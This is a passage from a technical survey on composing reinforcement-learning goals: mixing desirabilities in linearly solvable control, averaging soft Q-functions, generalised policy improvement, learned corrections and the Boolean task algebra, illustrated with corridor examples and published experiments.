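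When there are too many end states, a smaller set of components can do nearly as well. Todorov tested this on a disc-shaped region with 24,520 inner states and 4,163 end states around the edge. Each goal was to leave the disc in a chosen direction. Todorov built solutions from 70 or 40 components using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix with a few patterns. Both sets approximated the desirability z well. The soft value was harder to approximate because it depends on the logarithm of z, which magnifies small errors where z is close to zero. Near the edge, some approximate desirabilities were negative, so the soft value was undefined there.

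Mixing can also solve problems that the usual textbook methods don't cover. Control engineers have efficient solutions for "LQG" problems, in which the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and all the costs are quadratic. The cost of finishing in the wrong place must then be bowl-shaped, with one best point. Todorov mixed seven such goals, with targets spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and got a final cost that was nearly flat across a range of finishing points. Unlike any of the seven component controllers, the composite controller pushed the system into this range and then did nothing, to save energy.

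### From next states to actions

Todorov's method needs a full table of the passive dynamics, but most learning agents choose actions and don't have such a table. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues extended the result to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in *Will it Blend?* (2018) and *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They assume that each action leads to one definite next state, so choosing action probabilities is effectively the same as choosing next-state probabilities, and the reference policy takes the place of the passive dynamics.

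The goals may again differ only in their rewards at the end states, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. If the composite goal's final reward is the weighted log-sum-exp of the component rewards, then for every state and action

Q(s, a) = τ log Σ w_k exp( Q_k(s, a) / τ )

An agent can therefore learn each Q-function with a neural network and combine the networks' outputs, with no further training.

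As the temperature τ falls to zero, this formula becomes Q(s, a) = max Q_k(s, a), and the result applies to ordinary reinforcement learning without an entropy term. The weights disappear because a weight w only adds τ log w to a goal's reward. Weighting one goal nine times as heavily as another adds 2.2 units to its relative reward at a temperature of 1, but only 0.022 units at a temperature of 0.01. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the weights only matter if the policy keeps some randomness.

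*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) shows that few other ways of combining rewards work exactly. At an end state, the Q-value is the reward, so whatever function combines the rewards must also combine the Q-values. That function must then remain correct at every earlier state, after each application of the soft Bellman equation. The weighted log-sum-exp does so because it is a plain sum when written in terms of z.

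Van Niekerk and colleagues tested their result in a simple video game. The agent moves around a grid with walls and collects squares and circles coloured blue, beige or purple. It loses 0.1 per step and earns 1 for collecting a correct object, which also ends the episode. The researchers trained a separate network on each base task for 1.5 million steps, with only the screen image as input. They then took the maximum of the "purple" and "blue" Q-functions. In the sample runs they show, the resulting agent took the shortest path to the nearest object of either colour.

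They also report, from informal experience, that training one network directly on "purple or blue" was difficult. With too large an entropy bonus the agent behaved almost randomly, and with too small a one it settled on one kind of object and ignored the other. If that holds generally, mixing is useful even when there is enough time to train on the composite goal.

The theorem requires the base tasks to have the same end states. As the game is described, they don't quite, because a purple task ends only at a purple object. This doesn't cause a problem for "purple or blue", because if the path to a purple object runs through a blue one, the blue one is nearer and taking the maximum already selects it.

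In another test, the researchers mixed "beige square" and "purple circle" at a temperature of 1, varied the weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and counted the objects of each kind that the agent collected. They also combined "blue", "beige" and "purple" and let the episode continue after each pickup. The agent went on to collect every object. The theorem doesn't cover this case. The agent always goes for whichever object looks best at the moment, so its route can be poor if the task is to collect them all.

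### Where exactness fails

The conditions are strict, and mixing fails in the corridor if the two goals were learned under different passive dynamics. Suppose the robot learned the right goal on a day when a draught was pushing it, so that the passive walk moved right two thirds of the time. The right goal's desirabilities in cells 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.58, 0.82 and 0.94. Averaging these with the left goal's old values gives 0.68, 0.69 and 0.63. But both exits have a desirability of 0.55 under the mixture, so no cell's desirability can exceed 0.55, with or without the draught. The mixing fails because each z_k in a cell is an average of its values in the neighbouring cells under its own dynamics, and the sum of the two isn't such an average under either dynamics.

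End states cause the same kind of trouble. If the robot must stop at exit 4 under one goal but can walk away from it under the other, the two desirabilities obey different equations there. The usual remedy is to make every end state final under every goal, and give each goal's unwanted end states a very low final reward.

Discounting, which most reinforcement learning uses, also breaks the linearity. With a discount factor γ, the sum in the linear equation becomes Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)^γ, which is not linear in z. Dvijotham and Todorov leave out discounted problems for this reason. Their framework handles tasks with a fixed time limit and endless tasks with an average reward, but mixing is only guaranteed to be exact for tasks that end.

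The most restrictive condition concerns chance. Suppose an action sends the robot to exit 0 or exit 4 with equal probability, and the robot can't influence which. The expected final reward is −1.15 under both the left goal and the right goal, so the action's desirability is exp(−1.15) ≈ 0.32 under each, and the average is also 0.32. But under the mixture both exits have a desirability of 0.55, so the action's true desirability is 0.55.

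This happens because averaging rewards over uncontrolled outcomes means taking a geometric mean of desirabilities, which isn't linear. A geometric mean of sums is never less than the sum of the geometric means, so the combined solution can undervalue an action but never overvalue it. It can still lead to the wrong choice.

Van Niekerk and colleagues give a zero-temperature example in which an agent with three actions must reach a purple or a blue state and avoid a red one.

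| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two Q-values | True value for "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action c never fails, but an agent that has only separate Q-values for purple and blue will rate it as mediocre. Those Q-values don't encode the fact that every outcome of c achieves exactly one of the two goals.

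Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020), in *Jump Operator Planning*, found the same boundary when they put actions back into Todorov's framework. Their equation is linear when actions are deterministic and nonlinear otherwise, though they can still solve the nonlinear version iteratively.

Mixing works for Todorov's agents even though their world is random. Dvijotham and Todorov explain that this requires noise and control to be interchangeable. Anything that can happen by chance must be something the controller could also bring about, and vice versa. A motor with noisy torque may satisfy this, since the motor can push the arm in any direction the noise can. Traffic doesn't, because a driver can't choose how other cars behave. The assumption also prevents the designer from freely choosing the penalty on control, which is smaller for outcomes that are more likely by chance. In the continuous-time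 version, adding noise therefore reduces the penalty.

We could keep the equation linear when the agent can't fully control what happens next by conditioning exactly on optimality. But the agent would then be far too optimistic about chance events, which seems a serious flaw to accept for convenient algebra.

### Switching goals or sticking to one

So far the goals have differed only in their terminal rewards. If their running rewards differ too, there are two natural ways to define "mixing" them over time.

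In the last section, an even mixture was the robot's chance of success if a coin toss decided which goal counted. Over many steps, we could toss a new coin at every step or one coin for the whole trajectory. Suppose the robot picks A or B twice, returning to the same place in between. At each step, one goal gives A a likelihood of 1 and B 0.1, and the other goal swaps these likelihoods.

| Choices | First goal | Second goal | New coin each step | One coin for the trajectory |
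|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3025 | 0.505 |
| A, then B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3025 | 0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3025 | 0.1 |
| B, then B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.3025 | 0.505 |

If we flip a new coin at each step, A and B both score 0.55 every time, so the robot loses nothing by switching goals halfway. Switching is a bad idea if we flip only one coin for the whole trajectory, because a trajectory that serves each goal half the time fails at both. The single coin is the better description when we don't know which of two goals is right but the right one stays the same throughout.

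The table also shows why exact mixing requires shared running rewards. The sequence "A, then B" has a likelihood of 0.1 under both goals, so their average is also 0.1. That is the correct score for the single coin, but only a third of the correct score when a new coin is flipped at each step.

The single coin has a different drawback, which is that the best policy depends on the past. After choosing A, the robot should choose A again about 83% of the time, if its reference policy is even. After choosing B, it should choose A only 17% of the time, although it is standing in the same place with the same options. In general, the weight on each component controller is proportional to

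w_k × (the likelihood of the trajectory so far under goal k) × z_k(s)

The robot can deal with this by keeping a running total of the reward under each goal as part of its state. This makes the planning problem larger, since the robot has to plan for many possible totals.

When running rewards are shared, the middle factor is the same for every goal and cancels, leaving Todorov's weight, w_k z_k(s), which depends only on the current state. The two ways of mixing controllers then produce the same behaviour. This follows from Dvijotham and Todorov's formula for optimal control, in which a trajectory's probability is its passive probability times exp(total reward/τ), divided by the desirability of the starting state. If the final desirability is a weighted sum over goals, so is the probability of every trajectory. An agent that picks goal k at the start with probability m_k(s) and keeps it therefore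 follows each trajectory exactly as often as one that updates its weights at every step.

The two agents still have different control costs. In the middle of the corridor, the committed agent's controller departs from the random walk, at an average control cost of 0.39. The agent that updates its weights follows the random walk there, so its control cost is zero. The agents also react differently to a disturbance that isn't in the model. Suppose someone moves the robot from cell 1 to cell 3. The agent that updates its weights continues the random walk. The committed agent, which probably chose the left goal, now moves left about 70% of the time, incurring a control cost to head for the farther exit even though both exits are equally good.

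### Arms, rooms and taxis

Todorov showed this kind of switching in a preliminary model of human arm movements. The simulated arm has a shoulder and an elbow and moves in a horizontal plane. Its state is the two joint angles, their speeds and a count of how long the hand has been nearly still, which determines when a movement is over. The model has about 20 million states. Noise can move the arm only a little in one 0.02-second step, so each state leads to only about 50 others, and solving for one target took less than two minutes of computing time.

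Mixing the solutions for two distant targets produced a controller that took the hand to one or the other, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand on the way. With closer targets or gentler final costs, the mixture would guide the hand to a point in between. Mixing can therefore produce either a choice or a compromise, as it did for the robot's three corridors at different temperatures. The speed profiles for single targets looked realistic, but Todorov made no detailed comparison with human data. The model shows that mixing can handle a problem of this size, but it is little evidence about whether people mix solutions this way.

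*Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to teams of cooperating agents, such as drones. Each agent plans jointly with its neighbours, to avoid planning for the whole team at once. For a new target, the method mixes the old solutions, weighting each by how close its target is to the new one. The result is exactly optimal for the mixed final cost. But the point about compromise matters here, because if the old final costs are steep, the mixed cost favours reaching one of the old targets rather than a new one between them.

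Other researchers have used mixing to divide large problems into smaller ones. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, built a module that stores solutions to many component goals and finds the weights that come closest to a new goal. After learning to reach individual points, a simulated arm could immediately reach for any point in a rectangle. They then stacked these modules so that a higher level sets rewards according to which places are worth reaching, and the level below mixes its stored solutions to match.

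For a ring of N places, with a separate goal of reaching each one, they calculate that learning all the goals takes on the order of N² updates without the hierarchy and N log N with it. The saving comes from reusing solutions, so it disappears if there is only one goal to learn. Their demonstration in a grid of four rooms is weaker evidence because, although the hierarchy brought the agent close to its goal from the start of learning, the researchers had solved the higher level in advance.

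Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022), in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, object that the stacked modules need many extra states, add costs of their own and don't guarantee the best overall policy. Their alternative uses the one-goal-per-exit idea from the corridor. They divide the world into rooms and solve one component goal for each exit of a room. The desirability of any place in a room is then a weighted sum of these solutions, and the weights are the desirabilities of the exits. In our corridor, for example,

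z(cell 1) = 0.75 × z(exit 0) + 0.25 × z(exit 4)

If the exits lead to other rooms, their desirabilities aren't known in advance, but they can be found by solving a small set of linear equations. The solution gives the optimal policy for the whole building. Dividing the problem up doesn't make the policy worse, because the method doesn't have to commit to a subgoal at any level of the hierarchy.

The method saves a lot of storage when many rooms are identical, because they can share their solutions. For a hundred rooms of 25 cells each, it stores 486 numbers instead of 2,500. With only four such rooms, it stores 134, more than the 100 cells they contain.

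Infante and colleagues tested their method in worlds with up to 64 rooms and on a standard problem where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. It learned from fewer samples than both a learner without a hierarchy and a common hierarchical method. However, they ran each method with only four random seeds and measured errors only at the exits. The worlds were also small and regular, with at most 1,608 states in the taxi problem. If every room in a building were different, the method would have no solutions to share between rooms.

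## Averaging soft Q-functions, which composes approximately

Mixing suits an agent that has to achieve one goal or another. Robots more often have to satisfy several goals at once, such as reaching a shelf without hitting anyone. The composite reward is usually the sum or average of the component rewards, which corresponds to multiplying the optimality likelihoods. If the agent has already learned a soft Q-function for each goal, an obvious shortcut is to add or average the Q-functions too.

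Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) tried averaging on a real robot arm in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* and argued that it is much more useful for robots than mixing. It also has fewer conditions, since the goals may differ in their running rewards and the agent doesn't need to control every random outcome. But the combined Q-function is generally only an approximation.

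### Why the solutions don't multiply

If each action has a definite outcome, the desirability of a state is the average of exp(total reward/τ) over the trajectories that the agent would follow by default. If X is this exponential under one goal and Y is the exponential under another, the two component solutions give the averages E[X] and E[Y]. Adding the rewards multiplies X by Y on every trajectory, so the desirability under the composite goal is E[XY]. This generally differs from E[X]E[Y], and the difference is the covariance of X and Y, which the component solutions don't contain.

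In the corridor with two exits, the left goal gives exit 0 a desirability of 1 and exit 4 a desirability of 0.1, and the right goal swaps them. X and Y are the desirabilities of the exit reached under the left and right goals. Half of all random walks from the centre end at each exit, so E[X] and E[Y] are both 0.55, and multiplying these two solutions gives about 0.30. That is about three times the true desirability of the centre for the combined goal, which is 0.1 because XY is 0.1 at either exit.

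The product of the solutions can also be too low. If we add the left goal to itself, exit 0 has a desirability of 1 and exit 4 has 0.01, so the true value at the centre is about 0.51, but the product is still 0.30.

Averaging the rewards instead of adding them makes the direction of the error predictable. With weights w and 1 − w, the composite goal needs E[X^w Y^(1−w)], and Hölder's inequality states that

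E[X^w Y^(1−w)] ≤ E[X]^w E[Y]^(1−w)

The right-hand side is what we get by averaging the two soft values with the same weights, so averaging never underestimates the true value.

The proof uses the fact that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. We apply this to X/E[X] and Y/E[Y] on each trajectory, then average over trajectories. The arithmetic mean averages to exactly 1, so the geometric mean averages to at most 1. Multiplying both sides by E[X]^w E[Y]^(1−w) gives the inequality.

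### The corridor again

In the corridor, averaging the rewards gives both exits a reward of −1.15, or a desirability of 0.316. As with the mixture, the exits are equally good and the robot has no reason to steer, so the true desirability is 0.316 everywhere. Averaging the soft values gives a different result.

| Desirability | Exit 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
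| From averaged soft values | 0.316 | 0.502 | 0.55 | 0.502 | 0.316 |
| True value | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

Averaging the two controllers' values makes the middle of the corridor look better than either exit. From the middle, the left goal's controller leaves by exit 0 about 91% of the time, and the right goal's controller leaves by exit 4 equally often. The average therefore includes credit for both good endings, although the robot can only leave once.

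As a result, in cell 1 the robot weighs 0.316 for leaving against 0.55 for moving to the centre, so it moves inward with probability 0.55/(0.55 + 0.316) ≈ 0.635 instead of the correct 0.5. The composed controller therefore stays in the middle longer than it should, because both exits still seem attainable from there.

The robot's performance suffers less than the error in the value function suggests. Starting from the centre, it takes about 5.5 steps to leave instead of 4, and the unnecessary steering adds a penalty of about 0.10. Its actual soft value is −1.25, compared with an optimum of −1.15 and the averaged solution's estimate of −0.60. This error may not matter much if an agent uses its value function only to rank actions, but an agent that uses it to decide whether a task is worth attempting could be badly wrong.

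### When the error is small

Averaged Q-values still overestimate the true ones under uncontrolled chance, which breaks exact mixing. Suppose averaged Q-values are at least as high as the true ones in every possible next state s′. By Hölder's inequality, the average of the two soft values at s′ is at least the true soft value. Taking an expectation over next states and adding the averaged reward both preserve this order. This argument extends backwards from the end of the task, so the overestimate holds at every step.

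At each step, the inequality adds an error that depends on the component policies at s′. With equal weights it is

−τ log Σₐ √( π₁(a|s′) π₂(a|s′) )

If the two policies are identical, the sum is 1 and the error is zero. The less they overlap, the larger the error. Averaging is therefore exact if the component policies agree in every state the agent might reach. Two goals with very different rewards can still meet this condition if their policies choose the same actions.

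Averaging also gives the right policy if the whole task is a single choice, because the soft Q-function is then the reward. *PoEM* (2026), a method that uses existing policies to predict the results of reinforcement learning, applies this to language models by treating a complete response as one action. If each model is the exact optimum for its own reward, the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards is a product of the models' distributions, corrected for their shared reference model. Real training doesn't quite reach the optimum, so the method combines the rewards that the trained models implicitly represent.

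Over many steps, the errors accumulate. Haarnoja and colleagues bound their total for two goals with equal weights and a temperature of 1:

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

Here Q* is the true soft Q-function of the composite goal, and C satisfies

C(s, a) = γ E[ D(s′) + max C(s′, a′) ]

D(s′) is the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies at s′, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals −2 log Σ √(π₁π₂).

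The equation for C is an ordinary Bellman equation with the divergence as the reward. C is therefore the return of an imaginary adversary who steers the agent towards the states where its two policies disagree most. The proof requires only half the divergence, as the one-step error above suggests. The published theorem uses the full divergence, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

A second theorem bounds how much the agent loses by following the composed policy. The bound adds up C along the path this policy takes, although C is already a worst-case total for the whole future. Haarnoja and colleagues concede that the bound is probably quite loose. It is useless in the corridor, because the adversary can walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, adding divergence at every step, and without discounting the total has no limit.

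Still, the bound suggests that averaging should work better when the policies diverge less. Two different deterministic policies have an infinite divergence, but policies with more randomness overlap more, so the paper concludes that maximum-entropy policies should be easier to combine.

Randomness reduces the error, but the error stays finite even as the policies become deterministic. In reward units, it equals the divergence multiplied by the temperature. In the earlier choice between left and right, where each goal gives its preferred action 0 and the other −1, averaging overestimates the soft value by 0.01 at a temperature of 10, 0.12 at 1 and 0.43 at 0.1. The overestimate in this example can never exceed 0.5.

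### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested averaging in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a cylinder around a table. They trained three policies, one each to push it to the left, middle and right, with no vertical target, and a fourth to push it to the bottom, with no horizontal target. They then combined the bottom policy with each of the others.

They did this with three learning algorithms: soft Q-learning, which produces maximum-entropy policies; deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which produces deterministic ones; and normalized advantage functions (NAF), which can only represent Q-functions with a single peak. The table gives the cylinder's average distance from the target, first for a policy trained directly on the combined goal and then for the composed policy.

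| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.43 |

In eight of the nine cases, the composed policy did at least as well as the directly trained one, though the spread between runs was often as large as the differences. That is still a strong result for a method that needs no new experience of the combined goal. The researchers did train a new network to choose actions from the combined Q-function, but this reused old data and took very little time. When they used the same data to learn the combined goal from scratch, learning failed to converge in a reasonable time, so the component Q-functions supplied something that the raw data didn't readily provide.

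The table is weaker evidence that entropy matters, because DDPG's deterministic policies combined about as well as those from soft Q-learning. The goals are also unusually easy to combine, since one concerns horizontal position and the other vertical position.

In the experiment on a real robot, a Sawyer arm with seven joints learned to stack one Lego block on another in under two hours and succeeded in all 20 test trials. The researchers separately trained it to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. They then put the obstacle in the way and ran each policy 10 times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in 30% of trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in every trial.

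This shows that averaging can work on real hardware with imperfect learned Q-functions. But there was only one obstacle, in a fixed position, and both policies moved towards the same block, so the goals had little of the conflict that causes problems in the corridor.

### Evaluating old policies on the new goal

Generalised policy improvement is a more cautious way to reuse old solutions. It evaluates each old policy on the composite goal, rather than on the policy's own goal as averaging does, and at each step takes the action that looks best under any of the old policies.

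Agents often use successor features to do this efficiently. Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of certain features, such as the component rewards. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature from every state and action, written as a list ψ(s, a). For a new goal with weights w, the policy's Q-value is ψ(s, a) · w. The agent can therefore evaluate an old policy on a new weighted sum without running the policy again, though it must have observed all the features during training.

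Unlike averaging, generalised policy improvement guarantees that the new policy is at least as good on the new goal as every old policy. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), which studies this kind of transfer in teams of agents, gives the short proof. Choosing the best-looking action for one step and then following an old policy is at least as good as following that old policy from the start. The same is true if the agent chooses again at every later step.

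Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, extended the guarantee to maximum-entropy agents. The policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ exp( maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) / τ )

where Qᵢ is the soft value of old policy i on the new goal. They call averaging "compositional optimism", because it assumes that the agent can get the best returns on both goals at the same time. Generalised policy improvement is pessimistic by comparison. It assumes that after the next step, the agent will have to follow one of its old policies.

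In the corridor, the left goal's controller reaches an exit worth −1.15 whichever way it goes, but steering from the centre lowers its value by 0.39. Its value at the centre on the averaged goal is therefore −1.54, and the right goal's controller has the same value by symmetry. As a result, a robot in cell 1 undervalues the centre and is too likely to leave. The table compares the methods, all of which give leaving its correct value of −1.15.

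| Method | Estimated value of the centre | Chance of moving inward from cell 1 | Soft value achieved from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.60 | 63% | −1.25 |
| Generalised policy improvement | −1.54 | 40% | −1.18 |
| Exact solution | −1.15 | 50% | −1.15 |

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* (Liu and Ahmad, 2023) orders several such methods from those that overestimate to those that underestimate. It wrongly lists the average of all the old policies' values on the new goal as an overestimate. That average can't exceed the largest of those values, which generalised policy improvement uses and which never exceeds the true optimum. Averaging is optimistic only when each policy's value refers to its own goal.

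### Learning the correction

Instead of choosing between optimism and pessimism, Hunt and colleagues learn the size of the error. For a composite reward of b r₁ + (1 − b) r₂, they prove that

Q*(s, a) = b Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

where the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −τγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp( −C(s′, a′)/τ ) ]

The proof follows the same steps as Haarnoja and colleagues' lower bound, but without their approximation, which took the maximum of C over the next actions, as though an adversary were choosing. The exact formula takes a kind of soft average, in which actions that lead to future disagreement get less weight. This makes sense because the agent can avoid those actions.

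In cell 1, the correction is 0 for leaving, because nothing happens after the robot leaves, and 0.55 for moving to the centre. Subtracting 0.55 from the averaged value of −0.60 gives −1.15. The two actions are now equally good, so the robot takes each one half the time.

The correction requires the agent to learn a new function over all states and actions, much like the Q-function it was trying to avoid learning. To handle any weight b, the function must also take b as an input. Each pair of goals needs its own correction, and Hunt and colleagues warn that the estimation becomes much harder with more than two goals. With continuous actions, the sum in the formula becomes an integral that the agent has to estimate by sampling.

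The method has two advantages over learning a Q-function that takes b as an input. The agent doesn't need to have observed both rewards at the same time, because the formula contains only the two policies, and the experiments suggested that the correction may be easier to learn. But an agent that has learned the correction has in effect solved all the composite goals beforehand, so the method is "zero-shot" only at the moment when someone picks a weight.

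To save computation, one version learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This scaling would be correct if both policies were bell curves of equal width and the correction didn't depend on the action. Neither assumption is realistic, but the scaled correction worked nearly as well as the full one in most tests. In the one exception, using the pessimistic estimate as a floor fixed the problem.

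### Left-right, left-up and "tricky"

Hunt and colleagues compared the methods on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent moves diagonally. Each test combined two goals with equal weights.

In the left-right test, one goal rewards the agent for being on the left side of the grid and the other for being on the right. The agent can't be in both places, so it does best by picking one. Averaging the Q-functions produces an agent that doesn't commit to either side. Generalised policy improvement does well because the policy for either goal alone is already a good solution.

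In the left-up test, the agent can satisfy both goals by going to the top left corner. Averaging does well here, since some actions are good under both policies. Generalised policy improvement doesn't consistently use these actions, because it evaluates each old policy as if the agent had to keep following it, and neither policy aims for both rewards.

Both methods fail the "tricky" test. One corner has places with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two goals, and the opposite corner has a single place with rewards of (0.75, 0.75). An agent pursuing only one goal heads for the first corner, where it can get the full reward of 1. When the goals are weighted equally, however, the places in that corner are worth only 0.5 and the shared place is worth 0.75, so the best policy for the composite goal goes to the shared place, which neither single-goal policy would visit.

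| Test | Best plan | Averaging | Generalised policy improvement | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | Pick one side | Poor | Good | Good |
| Left-up | Go to the shared corner | Good | Worse than averaging | Good |
| Tricky | Go to the (0.75, 0.75) corner | Poor | Poor | Good |

The correction works in the tricky test because it is large in the corner where the two policies favor different actions. Subtracting it lowers that corner's estimated value below that of the shared corner. The shared corner is worth 0.75 whatever the weight b, so it is the best choice only if b is between 0.25 and 0.75.

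The researchers then built versions of the tricky test with continuous movement, where all the functions have to be neural networks. They used a point moving on a plane, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a simulated four-legged "ant". The learned correction found a good policy in all of them, while averaging did badly in all of them. Generalised policy improvement failed with the point and mostly failed with the arm, but it almost always took the ant to the shared reward. Its results depended noticeably on the temperature. Learning a Q-function that takes b as an input worked for the point and the arm, but not reliably for the ant.

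In a separate test with the ant, the two goals had no shared solution, as in the left-right grid. Averaging left the ant between the two targets, while the correction performed as well as generalised policy improvement. These results come from three to five training runs per method, on tasks the researchers designed to expose the weaknesses of the alternatives. They are good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but they don't measure how often goals are "tricky" in practice.

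I expect averaging to be unreliable when the best compromise is an option that is best for neither goal alone. A robot might have one policy for carrying soup quickly and another for carrying it without spilling, and both might ignore a cart with a lid because it is second best for each goal. Averaging the two Q-functions is not guaranteed to reveal that the cart is the best choice overall.

The danger arises when the cart is several steps away. Averaging would rate the cart correctly if it were one of the options in a single final choice.

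### Other ways of combining rewards

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) generalised the exact correction from averaging to any bounded function f of the component rewards. The agent first applies the same f to the old Q-functions to get a guess at the new task's optimal soft Q-function. The difference between the guess and the true Q-function is the optimal soft value function of another task. That task's reference policy is the policy derived from the guess, and its reward measures how far the guess is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation.

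An agent can therefore learn the correction with the same algorithm it uses for everything else. In a small spiral maze, the researchers combined "reach the left wall" and "reach the bottom wall" by taking the larger of the two rewards. Learning the correction converged much faster than learning the composite Q-function from scratch. The initial guess was already close in this case, and the agent had a complete model of the maze.

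In their 2023 paper on bounds, Adamczyk and colleagues show that for many functions f, applying f to the old Q-functions gives a bound on the new one without a learned correction. The shape of f determines whether the bound is upper or lower. The bound on the other side requires learning. They define "or" as the larger reward, "and" as the smaller, and "not" as the reward with its sign flipped. The table applies their bounds to the centre of the corridor.

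| Composite reward | Bound on its soft value | Bound at the centre | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (larger reward) | At least the larger component value | −0.60 | 0 |
| Left and right (smaller reward) | At most the smaller component value | −0.60 | −2.30 |
| Average of left and right | At most the average component value | −0.60 | −1.15 |
| Not left (sign flipped) | At least minus the component value | 0.60 | 1.70 |

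All four bounds hold, but none is tight. The first three are equal, although the true values range from −2.30 to 0. Both component values at the centre are −0.60, so their maximum, minimum and average are the same and can't be used to tell these composite goals apart.

One entry in the paper's table gives an upper bound for multiplying a reward by a constant above 1, and a note uses this bound to extend the averaging result to weights that sum to more than 1. The bound is correct if the agent gets a plain entropy bonus, but it becomes a lower bound if the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy, as in the paper's setup. In the coin-toss example, doubling the rewards gives a soft value of −0.57, while twice the original value is only −0.76. The same effect made the product too low when we added the left goal to itself.

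Adamczyk and colleagues use the bounds mainly to speed up learning, by penalising or clipping Q-values that violate them. They tested this on a six-by-six grid, where the composite goal was to reach the left side or the bottom. Penalising removed violations fastest, and fewer violations generally went with higher rewards during training. But this was not a demanding test of composition, because either old policy would have solved the composite goal by itself.

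A later paper removes the need to learn one side of the bound. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, show that any estimate of a soft Q-function, including an averaged one, gives both an upper and a lower bound on the true one. The agent applies the soft Bellman equation to the estimate once and finds the largest and smallest changes, Δ, over all states and actions. The true Q-value then lies between

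r(s, a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + min Δ/(1 − γ) ) and r(s, a) + γ( E[V(s′)] + max Δ/(1 − γ) )

where V is the soft value that follows from the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the division by 1 − γ multiplies the worst error by 100, so one badly estimated state can make the bounds very wide everywhere. In large problems, the agent can only estimate the extremes from a sample. The bounds sped up learning in simple mazes, but in those tests the estimates came from the agent's own training, not from combining old goals.

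### Composing less and preparing more

Recent work mostly still aims to solve new goals immediately, but relies less on averaged Q-functions. *Lever* (2026) reuses a library of stored policies and takes a weighted sum of their Q-functions only when future rewards don't count, where the sum is exact because each Q-value is just an immediate reward. When future rewards do count and the problem is small enough for a table, it recomputes the Q-values for the new reward from stored transitions. For neural networks, it picks the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy. Those Q-values are for the policies' original goals, so the guarantee of generalised policy improvement doesn't apply, and the paper describes the result as an approximation.

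*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides methods for achieving new goals without further training into two groups. Direct methods learn a Q-function that takes a description of the reward as an input. Hunt and colleagues' comparison method, for example, took the weight b as an input. Compositional methods learn an intermediate quantity, such as successor features, and reconstruct the Q-function from it for each new reward.

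Successor features evaluate old policies quickly, but as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they don't directly produce an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) tries to provide one for maximum-entropy agents. It trains a family of policies, indexed by a compact code for the reward, and proves that in the ideal case every maximum-entropy problem has a code that retrieves its optimal policy. An agent with such a family could add or average two rewards and then look up the policy for the result. This would avoid the error from averaging the two old solutions, but the policy's quality would still depend on how accurately the agent had learned the family.

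## Logical operations on goals: the Boolean task algebra

Averaging the rewards for two goals is one way to ask an agent for both, but it can reward an agent that achieves only one. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". They prove that an agent can learn a few tasks and then solve any logical combination of them with no further training. This requires the agent to learn more about each task, and it works only for fairly simple kinds of goals.

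### Goals as sets of end states

The tasks share their states, actions and dynamics, and every action has one definite result. As in van Niekerk and colleagues' work on mixing, the tasks differ only in the rewards they give at the end states. The three operations act on those rewards:

r(A or B) = max( r(A), r(B) )

r(A and B) = min( r(A), r(B) )

r(not A) = r(best) + r(worst) − r(A)

Here r(best) and r(worst) are the highest and lowest rewards that any of the tasks gives at that end state.

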